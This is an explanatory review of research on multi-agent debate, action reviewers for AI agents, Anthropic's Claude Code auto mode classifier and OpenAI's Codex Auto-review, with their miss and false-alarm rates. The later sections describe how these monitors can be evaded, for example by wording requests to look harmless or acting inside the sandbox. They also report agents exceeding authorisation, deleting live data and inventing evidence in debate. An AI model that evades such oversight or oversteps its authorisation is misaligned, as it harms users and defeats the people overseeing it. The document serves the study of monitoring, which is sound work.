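In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) did mix models, forming ten different groups of three agents from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. They compared the accuracy of each group's vote before and after two rounds of debate on three sets of questions. Accuracy fell in 21 of the 30 comparisons. On questions about everyday knowledge, it fell for all ten groups, by between 0.8 and 8.0 points. The largest fall, from 40.0 to 28.0 per cent, came when one Llama and two Mistral agents debated questions from MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects.

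However, debate raised accuracy for six of the ten groups on GSM8K, and on MMLU it raised the accuracy of a group with one agent of each kind from 57.8 to 63.4 per cent. Each figure comes from five runs of 100 questions, so a change of a point or two means little.

Wynn and colleagues also tracked individual agents' answers and found that more changed from right to wrong than from wrong to right. An agent was most likely to abandon a right answer when no other agent had given the same one. To discourage conformity, the researchers told the agents that they would earn a reward for a correct answer and nothing otherwise. Agents abandoned right answers about as often as before, and in many cases more often, so a bank probably can't prevent conformity by adding a sentence to the prompt.

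### What the peers add to a second attempt

Like Hao and colleagues, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, separated the influence of peers from the effect of answering again. They tested three conditions, each with ten copies of a model answering over three rounds, followed by a vote. In the debate, each copy received its own previous answer and those of the other nine. In isolated revision, it received a similar request to reconsider but only its own previous answer. In a further control, it received its peers' reasoning about unrelated problems, which lengthened the input without addressing the question.

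The tests were GSM-Hard, which puts large and unusual numbers into school mathematics problems, and MMLU-Hard, a selection of MMLU questions in subjects such as college physics and accounting. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Model and test | One copy, one answer | Debate | Isolated revision | Unrelated reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM-Hard | 25.6 | 58.8 | 61.0 | 63.2 |
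| Ministral-3-8B, GSM-Hard | 24.7 | 20.7 | 48.3 | 31.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM-Hard | 19.7 | 39.3 | 41.0 | 40.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU-Hard | 57.3 | 60.7 | 66.7 | 65.0 |
| Ministral-3-8B, MMLU-Hard | 53.7 | 62.0 | 65.3 | 65.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU-Hard | 46.0 | 45.0 | 47.7 | 43.7 |

Debate more than doubled Qwen's accuracy on GSM-Hard compared with a single answer. But isolated revision scored higher than debate in every row, although Llama's differences are small enough to be chance. Isolated revision also processed less than half as much text. Unrelated reasoning helped Qwen more than relevant reasoning did on both tests, perhaps because some arithmetic steps carried over from one problem to another.

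On GSM-Hard, one copy of Ministral answering once scored 24.7 per cent, and a vote among ten copies scored 27.7 per cent before any revision. After each copy had revised its answer twice in isolation, the vote scored 48.3 per cent, a gain of 20.6 points. Debate lowered the vote's score by 7.0 points. In a third of all cases, isolated revision solved the problem and debate did not, and in 96 per cent of those at least one debater had begun with the right answer.

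In the final round, a Ministral copy with the right answer on GSM-Hard abandoned it 70.0 per cent of the time, while a copy with a wrong answer corrected it 10.7 per cent of the time. For Qwen, the rates were 6.9 and 18.8 per cent. According to *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026), if a wrong agent becomes right with probability a in each round, and a right agent becomes wrong with probability b, average accuracy moves towards a / (a + b). The formula gives 73 per cent for Qwen and 13 per cent for Ministral.

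Both models started at about 25 per cent, so the formula correctly predicts a rise for Qwen and a fall for Ministral, whose individual copies ended the debate at 14.4 per cent. The formula is only a rough guide, because it treats the rates as fixed, but Hao and colleagues found that they depend strongly on how many peers are right.

Some design choices may have made debate look worse than it is. Each copy saw only the first 140 tokens (words or parts of words) of a peer's reasoning, and an argument cut off halfway is hard to check. Bertalanič and Fortuna also limited the length of answers. With 350 tokens per answer on MMLU-Hard, Ministral's debate scored 26.3 points below isolated revision, largely because 82 per cent of the debaters' final answers were unreadable. With 1,024 tokens, the gap shrank to 3.3 points. The GSM-Hard tests also used the 350-token limit, but fewer than 1 per cent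 of answers there were unreadable.

### Debate and voting at equal cost

Giving the vote as many answers as the debate also removes the advantage of extra computation. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) had three agents debate for three rounds, which takes nine answers, and compared the result with a vote among nine independent answers from the same small model. Debate beat a single answer by 3.3 points on GSM8K, 6.6 on MMLU and 5.7 on questions about everyday knowledge, but it had no advantage over the nine-answer vote.

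Here the debaters corrected more answers than they turned wrong, the reverse of what Wynn and colleagues found. Mixed teams overturned 63.7 per cent of wrong first-round majorities, compared with 42.9 per cent for teams of identical agents. But a vote over nine independent answers removed at least as many errors as the discussion did.

An equal number of answers still favours debate, because debaters must also read. In this experiment, the debate and the vote generated about the same amount of text, but the debate processed 3.4 times as much in total. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi works out how many independent answers would use as much text as a debate. For K agents and T rounds, where agents read only the previous round's answers, the number is:

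K × T + (T − 1) × K × (K − 1) × r

Here r is the length of an answer divided by the combined length of the question and the answer. With three agents, three rounds and answers as long as the question, r is 0.5, so a vote with the same text budget would have 9 + 2 × 3 × 2 × 0.5 = 15 voters instead of nine.

A debate and a vote can be usefully compared even if they use somewhat different amounts of computation. If a vote that uses less computation equals or beats a debate, the discussion did not justify the extra computation. If the debate wins, the extra computation may be the reason. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi applied this rule to nine published studies of multi-agent systems, including debates. The multi-agent system had beaten a single answer in 123 comparisons. In 53 of these, the advantage disappeared when the system was compared with repeated answers from one model.

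The multi-agent systems scored an average of 4.2 points lower than baselines that used repeated answers or a matched computing budget, and they scored lower on average in each of the eight studies that allowed this comparison. In one study with a different type of baseline, the multi-agent systems scored higher. In a new experiment on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, debate scored 1.5 points lower than a vote that used the same amount of text.

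A single longer attempt can use even fewer tokens. Bertalanič and Fortuna gave one Qwen agent room for a long answer and told it to check its work. The agent scored 66.7 per cent on MMLU-Hard using 619 tokens, compared with 60.7 per cent for a debate that used 17,401. But the same instruction lowered Ministral's accuracy on GSM-Hard from 24.7 to 18.7 per cent, so a bank would have to test the instruction on its own model.

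### When debate wins

Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, blame debate's failures on the instructions that agents usually receive. They found that agents told to persuade a judge of an assigned position invented evidence and overstated their claims. They also prove that, in the worst case, this competition produces messages that carry no information about the right answer. Agents pushed towards agreement dropped disagreements that a judge could have used, and a strong agent sometimes gave up a correct judgement to match a weaker one.

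In their alternative, ColMAD, each debater is told to supply evidence the other has missed, concede correct points and look for faults in its own claims. A program checks that quotations match the source exactly. The judge then reads the full exchange, including any remaining disagreement. In the loan case, the income agent could quote the payslip to the judge without having to persuade the policy agent.

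Chen and colleagues tested the method on finding mistakes in GPT-4's responses, a task closer to review than an exam is. They scored it with F2, which combines the share of faulty responses that a system flags with the share of its flags that are correct, weighting the first more heavily. Over ten runs, GPT-4o-mini alone averaged 81.0 and Llama-3.1-70B alone averaged 77.3. When the two models debated under ColMAD, they scored 83.5 with GPT-4o-mini as judge and 83.1 with Llama as judge, gains of 2.6 and 2.1 points over the better model alone. Agreement-seeking debate scored 82.1 and 82.4, so it achieved roughly half of the gain or more without the new method. Competitive debate scored 62.1 and 71.0.

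The gain also held when token use was equal. At about 14,700 tokens per case, ColMAD beat a vote among 14 answers from either model alone. A vote that drew on both models levelled off at about 82. This is the best evidence among these experiments that discussion can add something that repeated answers do not. But when GPT-4o-mini debated with the much weaker Mistral-Small, the pair scored 79.4, less than GPT-4o-mini alone.

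F2 penalises false alarms only lightly, so it cannot replace separate miss and false alarm rates. If half of the responses contained mistakes, a system that flagged every response would score 83.3.

ColMAD had its largest effect on prompts designed to elicit harmful replies. The better of two small models working alone gave harmful replies to between 10 and 15 per cent of these prompts, depending on the number of model calls. The pair did so for at most 0.3 per cent, but a system that refused every request would do equally well on this measure. Debate did not improve accuracy on GSM8K, where both models were already right about 90 per cent of the time.

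The next table collects results in which debate beat something stronger than a single answer from an average agent.

| Setting | Compared with | Gain from debate |
|---|---|---|
| Finding mistakes, two models of similar ability (Chen and colleagues) | The better model alone, and votes at equal cost | 2.1 to 2.6 points of F2 over the better model |
| GPT-4o-mini, Llama and Mistral together, MMLU (Wynn and colleagues) | Vote on first answers | 5.6 points |
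| One model in several roles, medicine (Choi and colleagues) | Vote on first answers | 1.8 points |
| Llama and Ministral together, GSM-Hard (Bertalanič and Fortuna) | Isolated revision by the same team | 12.0 points |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU-Hard (Bertalanič and Fortuna) | Isolated revision | 3.0 points |

Most of these wins involve different models or roles, but mixed teams do not always win. The 12-point gain comes from a single run of 100 problems, and the same team lost 6.5 points on MMLU-Hard. A team of Qwen and Llama agents did worse with debate than with isolated revision on both tests. On current evidence, debate is most likely to win when the agents are about equally able and tend to miss different things.

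There is plenty of room for improvement. Chen and colleagues calculated that a judge who always sided with the correct agent would remove between 18 and 77 per cent of errors, depending on the models and the task. Choi and colleagues prevented any agent that had reached the right answer from changing it, which raised Qwen's average to as much as 83.6 per cent, compared with 76.9 per cent for a vote. That method requires the answer key. A practical substitute, in which agents often adopt the majority's answer, reached 76.3 per cent, slightly below the vote.

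### Debating only the uncertain cases

If debate sometimes helps but always takes more computation, a system could reserve it for doubtful cases. It would need a way to identify those cases, and an agent's stated confidence is a poor guide. In Bertalanič and Fortuna's tests on GSM-Hard, agents reported a confidence of 100 out of 100 for between 78.5 and 95.6 per cent of their first answers, depending on the model. After debating, copies of Ministral reported an average confidence of 98.1 but were right 14.4 per cent of the time.

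Disagreement among independent answers is a more useful signal. ColMAD skips the discussion when its two agents initially agree. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) uses three independent votes to decide whether to hold a debate. In that study, debate did only slightly better than voting on average, because its wins and losses on individual questions largely cancelled out. As the title indicates, the votes could identify cases where debate was safe, but not those where it was useful.

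Selective debate therefore seems more useful for saving money than for raising accuracy. It also cannot correct an error that all the agents share, because they agree from the start and no debate begins.

### Stronger models and divided evidence

Most agents in these experiments ran on small open models, and none of the experiments described in detail here used a leading model from 2026. Bertalanič and Fortuna made two preliminary checks with stronger models. Qwen2.5-32B scored 58.6 per cent on GSM-Hard after debate and 63.0 per cent after isolated revision, a wider gap than with the 7B version. By the end of the debate, 96.5 per cent of the debaters in an average team gave the same answer, and no team changed its answer in the last round.

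The other check used Qwen3-8B, a small model trained to reason at length before answering. Its copies changed only 2.2 to 6.1 per cent of their answers in a round. On GSM-Hard, debate scored 72.0 per cent and a vote on the first answers scored 73.0. On MMLU-Hard, debate scored 90.0 per cent, the vote 86.0 and a single answer 85.0, but debate used 14.6 times as much text as the single answer. Better reasoning may make agents harder to mislead and leave them fewer errors to correct, so debate may do less harm and less good. Two checks on about 100 questions per test cannot establish this for today's leading models.

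These experiments are also limited because the agents usually receive identical questions. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves that discussion cannot add information about the answer if every agent has the same evidence. Discussion can still help a model use that evidence better, but so can more time or more attempts. In a real review, one agent may have information that the others don't, as when only the income agent opens the payslip.

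*PACE* includes a test of this situation, called Hidden Profile, in which each agent receives a different part of the evidence. The debating agents did better than a set of independent answers that used less compute, but worse than a control group that exchanged messages with mismatched content, and worse than random guessing among the four options. The test used one open model, so it does not show that agents in general fail to pool what they know. Still, a bank shouldn't assume that an agent with the decisive document will get the others to use it.

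Each of these questions also has one accepted answer, and a wrong answer has no consequences. The score counts every mistake equally, but approving a loan that the borrower cannot repay harms different people, in different ways, than refusing one that she can repay. The tests also don't show how often agents would stop a harmful action without blocking too many harmless ones, because the agents' answers could not start or stop a payment.

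## Tests and usage records of reviewers that can block an action

Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *No Action Without a NOD*, tested a reviewer that decides whether an action goes ahead. Their agents serve customers of a simulated shop and airline, where a mistake can cancel the wrong order or change the wrong flight. Anthropic and OpenAI have published figures on similar reviewers in their coding agents, which run commands on real computers. Most of this evidence is about catching errors, but some is also relevant to accountability, because the reviewers in the coding agents replace a person who used to approve actions one by one.

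### Three agents at a service desk

NOD stands for the system's three agents, a navigator, an operator and a director. The navigator keeps a structured summary of what the customer wants, which conditions apply, what information is missing and how far the work has got, and updates it after every message and tool result. The operator reads the summary, talks to the customer and proposes the next step. A step that only looks something up runs immediately. If the step would change something outside the conversation, such as an order or a stored address, the director first checks it against the summary, the conversation and the company's rules.

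The director can return three verdicts. PASS lets the action run. REVISE stops it and sends the task back to the navigator, which corrects the summary before the operator makes a new proposal. If the new proposal would also change something, the director checks that too and returns ABORT to block it if it still looks unsafe. In the main tests, the navigator and operator shared one of six open models, while the director ran on GPT-5.1, a stronger model from OpenAI.

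Yang and colleagues compared NOD with several other systems on two parts of τ²-Bench, a set of customer service tasks in which a language model plays the customer and a program checks the result. The other systems included a single model acting alone and a model that audited each action it proposed before the action ran. In the table, precision is the share of executed changes that were correct, coverage is the share of required changes that the agent made correctly, and success is the share of tasks completed. The figures are percentages averaged over the six models.

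| System | Shop: precision | Shop: coverage | Shop: success | Airline: precision | Airline: coverage | Airline: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model, no audit | 78.9 | 58.9 | 40.7 | 80.5 | 72.1 | 34.2 |
| One model auditing itself | 79.5 | 55.1 | 38.4 | 82.6 | 71.3 | 37.6 |
| NOD | 88.2 | 68.8 | 54.9 | 92.0 | 61.8 | 43.8 |

Self-auditing made little difference. NOD cut the share of executed changes that were wrong from 20.5 per cent under self-auditing to 11.8 per cent in the shop, and from 17.4 to 8.0 per cent in the airline. But in the airline it made fewer of the changes that customers needed. In tests on the four Qwen models, this loss came from the director, as coverage of needed changes in the airline was 73.0 per cent without it and 62.7 per cent with it.

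NOD has a task summary and a stronger model as well as a separate reviewer, called the director, so the comparison in the table doesn't isolate the effect of review. Yang and colleagues therefore removed the parts in turn. In the shop, a single Qwen model completed 41.2 per cent of tasks on average. Adding the summary raised this to 50.0 per cent, and adding the director as well raised it to 53.4, so most of the gain came from the summary. Precision was 77.4 per cent for the single model, 78.1 with the summary and 87.4 with the director as well, so nearly all the reduction in wrong changes came from the review.

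A director that ran on the same Qwen model as the other two agents barely helped in the shop, where precision was 78.8 per cent. It helped more in the airline, where precision was 88.2 per cent, compared with 82.5 for the summary alone. But the reviewer doesn't have to be stronger than the agent to help. When GPT-5.1 filled all three roles, precision in the shop was 91.5 per cent, compared with 86.6 for GPT-5.1 alone.

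Yang and colleagues also varied how strict the director was, using Qwen3-14B for the other two roles. In the shop, moving from the most lenient instructions to the strictest raised precision from 83.4 to 87.7 per cent but lowered success from 50.9 to 45.3. A bank would face the same trade-off, because stricter review would mean paying out fewer bad loans but also completing fewer good ones.

In one transcript that Yang and colleagues present as a success, the reviewed system still made serious mistakes. A customer exchanging a pair of earbuds was due a refund of $26.48. The agent kept insisting that the customer's gift card could not take the refund because its balance was only $17, as if the refund were a charge. The shop's software had also already registered the exchange by the time the agent asked for a final confirmation. The single model did worse on the same task, inventing a credit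 card and then handing the customer over to a human.

### Misses, false alarms and the choice of what to review

Precision depends on how many of the changes that ran were wrong, so subtracting it from one does not give the miss rate, which is the share of wrong proposals that the director let through. Studies of similar systems give some idea of how often reviewers miss wrong actions and how often they block legitimate ones. *Parallax* (2026), a layered system for checking agents' actions, blocked none of 50 legitimate actions in its default setting and 18 of them, or 36 per cent, in its strictest. Fourteen of the 18 false alarms came from a classifier trained on a different kind of text, which labelled ordinary emails and file operations as malicious with 100 per cent confidence.

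*StepGuard* (2026) describes a reviewer that examines each tool call before it runs, and analyses 307 false alarms and 268 misses. The false alarms were mostly overcautious judgements. The misses had more varied causes, and many involved several steps that were harmful only in combination. To catch these combinations, a reviewer has to connect what the user asked for, what the agent is allowed to do and what each step has already changed.

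*Knowing When to Intervene* (Sawarni, Xing and colleagues, 2026), a randomised experiment at Stanford, provides better evidence on when review helps. Each time an agent proposed a tool call, a program chose at random, with equal probability, whether to run it directly or send it to GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI model. Luna could approve the call, replace it or ask the customer for more information. Because the choice was random, any systematic difference in results is due to the review rather than the kind of case reviewed. However, the outcome measured was task success, so the experiment doesn't provide miss or false alarm rates.

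When the small model GPT-5 nano was the shop's agent, review improved success both for calls that changed something and for calls that only looked something up. With Claude Haiku 5.5, a newer Anthropic model, review had an average effect close to zero on lookups, though reviewing requests for account details still helped. In a second test, on a simulated phone, reviewing every call that dealt with time or calculations raised GPT-5 nano's score by 1.8 points, which could be due to chance. Reviewing only the calls that turned a date into a timestamp raised it by 6.9 points (margin of error 1.2 to 12.6). Sawarni and colleagues made many such comparisons without adjusting for their number, so the timestamp result needs another test.

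The gain from reviewing lookups matters because designers often exempt them from review. NOD exempts them, as does the system in *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026), which lets an agent read the user's own mail, calendar or bank data unchecked because reading does no harm unless the agent acts on what it reads. Checking only actions is a sensible way to protect against theft or deletion, but not against errors made during reading, such as the misread income in the loan example.

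### How Anthropic's auto mode checks a command

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, edits files and runs commands on a developer's computer. By default, it used to ask for permission before each edit or command. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* described an alternative in which a classifier, then running on the model Claude Sonnet 4.6, approves or blocks actions in the user's place.

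Fixed rules settle the simplest cases. Tools that cannot change anything, such as a file search, run at once. So do specific commands that the user has allowed in advance, but auto mode suspends permissions broad enough to let any program run. Edits to files inside the project also go ahead without review, since the developer can inspect and undo them later. Everything else goes to the classifier, including most system commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project.

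The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, ending with the proposed one. It does not receive the agent's explanations or its tools' output. Anthropic leaves these out so that neither the agent's arguments nor outside text can sway the verdict. It also found that adding them made the classifier worse at spotting actions that went beyond the user's request. Leaving out the user's messages too produced the fewest misses, but the classifier then blocked things users had plainly asked for.

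With this design, the classifier can mainly check whether an action was authorised. If an agent tries to cancel a job called "abc123", the classifier cannot check whether the agent found that name in a list or made it up. A loan reviewer built the same way could detect that nobody had authorised the payment, but not that the income figure was wrong, because it would never receive the payslip.

The classifier's first stage gives only a yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it allows the action, the action runs. If it blocks, the classifier reviews the same material again, reasoning step by step before giving a final verdict. Auto mode therefore stops an action only when both stages block it. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* uses the same order, with a strict audit followed by a reasoning model that re-examines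 only the flagged calls.

After a block, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer method without trying to get around the refusal. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking a person for approval. If it is running with no user at the screen, it shuts down instead.

Claude Code can also hand part of a task to another agent. The second agent receives the assignment as if a user had written it, so everything in it appears authorised. The classifier therefore checks the assignment before the handover, while it can still compare the text with the user's own words. It checks the second agent's actions again when the work comes back, but by then it can only attach a warning.

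### The results of March 2026

Anthropic measured false alarms on 10,000 tool calls by its own employees. It measured misses on 52 real cases in which the agent had tried something beyond what the user had authorised, and on 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data outside.

| Measure | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms, 10,000 real calls | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Misses, 52 real overreaching actions | 6.6% | 17% |
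| Misses, 1,000 synthetic data leaks | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage cancelled about 95 per cent of the false alarms. It also let through about one in nine of the overreaching actions that the first stage had caught. Without the second stage, the classifier would have interrupted harmless work about twenty times as often, and many developers would probably have turned it off.

Seventeen per cent of 52 cases is about nine actions, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 9 to 30 per cent. The estimate is also uncertain because Anthropic included an action only if an employee had refused it or someone had flagged it afterwards, which leaves out overreach that nobody noticed. The classifier did much better on the synthetic cases than on the real ones. The two sets contain different kinds of harm, but the gap is still a reason to be careful with results from synthetic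 cases alone.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, one user asked the agent to "clean up the PR", a proposed change to shared code. The classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the code's history, which the user had not mentioned. A loan reviewer could similarly mistake a manager's message to "get this file finished today" for an instruction to pay. Anthropic tried changing the classifier's instructions but found no wording that fixed the problem without doing more harm than good.

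Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably worse for a developer who carefully checks every action. How well the classifier replaces human review therefore depends on how carefully people check.

### People and the classifier on the same commands

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports a later study in which a research firm had 1,053 paid testers use the coding agent in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did nothing, because only the text had changed. The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6 per cent), and the classifier blocked 937 (89 per cent).

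Anthropic reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, and testers blocked 6 that the classifier had allowed.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If the tester and the classifier had each been able to block a command, together they would have stopped 943, only 6 more than the classifier alone. The human veto would have added so little mainly because the testers caught few dangerous commands of any kind. It also mattered that the testers and the classifier tended to miss the same commands. If their errors had been independent, the testers would have caught about 16 of the classifier's 116 misses, which is still a small gain.

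Many systems send people only the actions that a classifier blocks. With that setup, no person would have seen the 116 misses, because the classifier had approved those commands.

Approval fatigue, the loss of attention after many similar requests, seems to explain some of the testers' poor performance. They blocked about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate did not change. But even the testers' early rate was very low, so fatigue cannot explain most of the failures. Some testers may not have understood the commands, and others may not have read them.

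Anthropic also cites users' approval of 97 per cent of permission requests, up from the 93 per cent it reported in March. This figure alone is weak evidence of inattention, because an attentive person would also approve 97 per cent of requests if 97 per cent were harmless. The comparison with plans is slightly more informative. Users reject 39 per cent of the whole plans that Claude Code presents for approval. They may reject a plan because they dislike the approach rather than because it is dangerous, but they evidently read it. A bank that wants a person's attention would do better to ask for approval rarely, and only on decisions large enough to need thought.

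The study's weaknesses affect the testers and the classifier differently. The testers were not working on their own code, had nothing to lose if it was damaged and may not have known which files mattered. A developer protecting a real product might do much better. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, which may have made them more careful than usual. The inserted commands were "clearly dangerous" and replaced a request that belonged to the task. The classifier compares each action with what the user asked for, so these commands were probably easier for it to catch than real overreach, which tends to look like a reasonable way to finish the job.

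Anthropic also gives no false alarm rate for these sessions, and a reviewer that blocked every command would have scored 1,053 out of 1,053. The 0.4 per cent figure from March makes it unlikely that the classifier was blocking nearly everything, but it comes from a different set of actions and an earlier version. By August, Anthropic had given the classifier more information, including whether a code repository is public and whether a command would discard unsaved changes. Anthropic published the study in the announcement that made auto mode the default, so it had an obvious interest in the outcome. These limitations could well reduce the difference of 800 commands to 6, but they are unlikely to reverse it.

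### What happened in real sessions

Anthropic also examined real use of Claude Code in May and June 2026. It took flagged sessions from users who had agreed to share their data, using flags from its safety software, and had a model grade each one on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had requested the action. The model found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleted rows in a live database, in 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode.

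These percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, so the comparison is fair only if the safety software flagged both kinds equally often. Suppose there were 100,000 sessions of each kind, and the software flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 3,000 auto mode sessions. Serious harm would then have occurred in 63 manual sessions and 72 auto mode sessions, making manual approval look slightly safer. Auto mode's advantage disappears once the software flags its sessions about 2.6 times as often as manual ones. It might well flag them more often, because the agent works for longer without stopping in auto mode and so takes more actions that could be flagged. Anthropic does not publish the flagging rates.

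Users also choose which mode to work in. Anthropic recommends that they check high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. If they do, manual sessions contain more opportunities for serious harm, which would make auto mode look safer than it is even if the flagging rates were equal. The figures agree with the testers' results, but they can't show that auto mode caused the difference. Anthropic could find out by assigning the mode at random, as Sawarni and colleagues did with individual actions, and counting serious harm across all sessions.

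Usage records from customers are harder still to interpret. At Gusto, a company that uses auto mode, about 10 per cent of sessions include at least one block, which Anthropic offers as evidence that the classifier is useful. But at a false alarm rate of 0.4 per cent per action, a session with 26 harmless actions has about a 10 per cent chance of at least one false alarm. Three cases from inside Anthropic are more informative because they describe what the classifier stopped. In one, an employee asked the agent to set up read-only access to billing data, and the agent tried to assign a role with full administrative control. These cases show that the classifier catches real overreach, but not how often.

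### OpenAI's Auto-review

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works inside a sandbox, a restricted part of the computer where it can edit certain files and run commands but cannot, for example, freely use the internet. Codex must ask for permission to do anything outside the sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes how a second agent can answer these requests in the user's place. At the time, that agent ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking.

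OpenAI's reviewer gets more material than Anthropic's classifier. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, a guide for users, it typically receives the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, the relevant tool calls with their results and the exact request. It does not receive the agent's hidden reasoning. It can also look at files to fill gaps in its knowledge, but it rarely does. A loan reviewer of this kind could find the error, but only by opening the payslip.

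If the reviewer denies a request, Codex must find a substantially safer way to proceed or ask the user. The program halts the agent after three denials in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews.

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the workload with a snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and needed no review. The reviewer approved 713 of the remaining 720 and denied 7. After four denials, Codex found a safer alternative, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. With manual approval, Codex would have interrupted users 720 times.

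The snapshot shows how seldom the reviewer interrupts people, but not how accurate it is, because some of the 7 denials may have been false alarms and some of the 713 approvals may have been misses. As a measure of usability, Trębacz and colleagues report that the reviewer approved 99.1 per cent of a sample of requests that users had approved. If all those users were right, the reviewer's false alarm rate was 0.9 per cent. But one argument for Auto-review is that users approve commands without fully understanding them. Whenever the reviewer denied a dangerous command that a careless user had approved, this measure counted the denial as a mistake.

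Trębacz and colleagues used synthetic cases to measure misses because dangerous actions are too rare in OpenAI's own traffic. The reviewer missed 9.7 per cent of the synthetic overreaching actions, and Anthropic's classifier missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases. These rates don't show which product is better, because each company tested its own on a different set of cases that it had assembled itself. A bank choosing between such reviewers would need to test both on the same actions.

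Both companies have also tested their reviewers against deliberate attacks, and neither claims that its reviewer stops them all.

Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review does not guarantee security and should not be treated as protection against a model that deliberately hides its intentions. Such a model could word its request to look harmless, or do its damage inside the sandbox, where the reviewer would never examine it. In the snapshot, 93 per cent of all actions took place there. Anthropic's classifier never receives the model's explanation, so a dishonest one would not mislead it, but it too lets edits inside the project pass without review.

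The figures for both products therefore measure how well a reviewer catches an agent that oversteps while trying to help. They are weaker evidence of how well it would catch an agent working against its users, and they don't cover factual errors. Neither company tested whether its reviewer would notice that an authorised, routine action was based on a wrong number.

### Who can answer for an approval

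In the testers' results, replacing the person with the classifier raised the number of dangerous commands blocked from 143 to 937. This change improved error-catching but reduced accountability, because there was no longer a human approver whom an employer could question.

The reviewers also explain their refusals more fully than their approvals. NOD's instructions require the director to give reasons for an ABORT and to leave the explanation empty for a PASS. The first stage of auto mode answers only yes or no, and it allowed 91.5 per cent of the harmless calls in Anthropic's test. It also allowed some of the overreaching actions, and an investigator would have no reasoning to examine for those approvals. OpenAI's reviewer returns a rationale with its decision, and Codex stores its review transcripts on the user's computer by default.

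These records can support accountability if somebody is obliged to act on them. OpenAI (2026) reports that it logs its employees' requests to Codex, the decisions to approve or deny actions, and the results. When a security alarm goes off, another AI system analyzes these logs and reports to the security team, which can then question the employee who gave the original instruction. The team is therefore something like a forum in Bovens's sense, although it is part of the company whose product it is investigating.

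Codex also lets a user overrule a denial. The user selects a denied action and approves a single retry of exactly that action. The reviewer checks it again and may still refuse if the policy doesn't allow users to override that kind of denial. An override gives an investigator better evidence than an ordinary approval, because it shows that a person knew of a specific objection and decided to go ahead anyway. A bank could use the same rule for payments that its reviewer blocks.

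But overrides can occur only after a denial, and OpenAI's snapshot contained 7 denials and 713 approvals. For the approved actions, the relevant human decisions came earlier, when someone wrote the reviewer's policy, set the sandbox's boundaries and switched on automatic review. In a company, an administrator can make these decisions for everyone. Anthropic now switches on automatic review by default for many Claude Code users. Auto mode became the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans on 14 August 2026, and on 22 October Anthropic announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps. Users can still switch back to approving each action themselves.

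## Studies of deliberation transcripts: whether the discussion explains the decision

Agents that deliberate leave much more text than a reviewer that blocks actions, which may store only a verdict. An auditor, a customer or a patient might expect that text to explain the decision. Several research groups have tested whether it does by comparing transcripts with the evidence the agents had. Their findings matter mainly for accountability, because people who hold a system to account need a record they can question. Some findings also help explain why discussion corrects fewer errors than designers hoped.

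### An audit of six medical systems

*Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (Zhu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) examined six systems in which agents act as doctors. One of them, MedAgents, recruits specialists to suit the case. A coordinating agent merges their opinions into a report, and the specialists review it until they agree or run out of rounds. HealthcareAgent adds reviewers for ethics, emergencies and medical errors. ReConcile has no coordinator and ends with a vote weighted by the agents' confidence.

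The systems answered multiple-choice questions from six sets, three of written medical problems and three about medical images, such as X-rays and tissue slides. Zhu and colleagues ran each system with four models on 100 questions from each set, which gave 14,400 cases. All the agents in a team used the same model. The teams beat a single model in some combinations, but many scored lower where the single model was already strong.

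GPT-5.2 labelled problems in 720 transcripts, and two clinical experts merged the labels into ten types of failure. Two experts then separately labelled 360 other transcripts and found no further types. Their agreement was 0.76 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Another model, Gemini-3-Flash, served as the auditor. At fixed points, it read the case and the discussion so far and judged whether a particular failure had occurred, without intervening.

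| Phase | Failure | Share of audited cases |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the case | An agent states a fact that the text or image does not support | 16.6% |
| Reading the case | An agent answers without using the required image or text | 4.6% |
| Discussion | An agent adds nothing to earlier views | 98.4% |
| Discussion | An agent shows no specialist reasoning | 42.7% |
| Discussion | The assigned specialty does not fit the task | 22.7% |
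| Discussion | Contradictory claims remain unresolved | 9.3% |
| Decision | A speaker's role replaces a check of the evidence | 28.8% |
| Decision | The coordinator reverses itself without new evidence | 18.5% |
| Decision | The coordinator ignores incompatible reasons for the same answer | 5.5% |
| Decision | A wrong majority overrides a correct minority | 5.1% |

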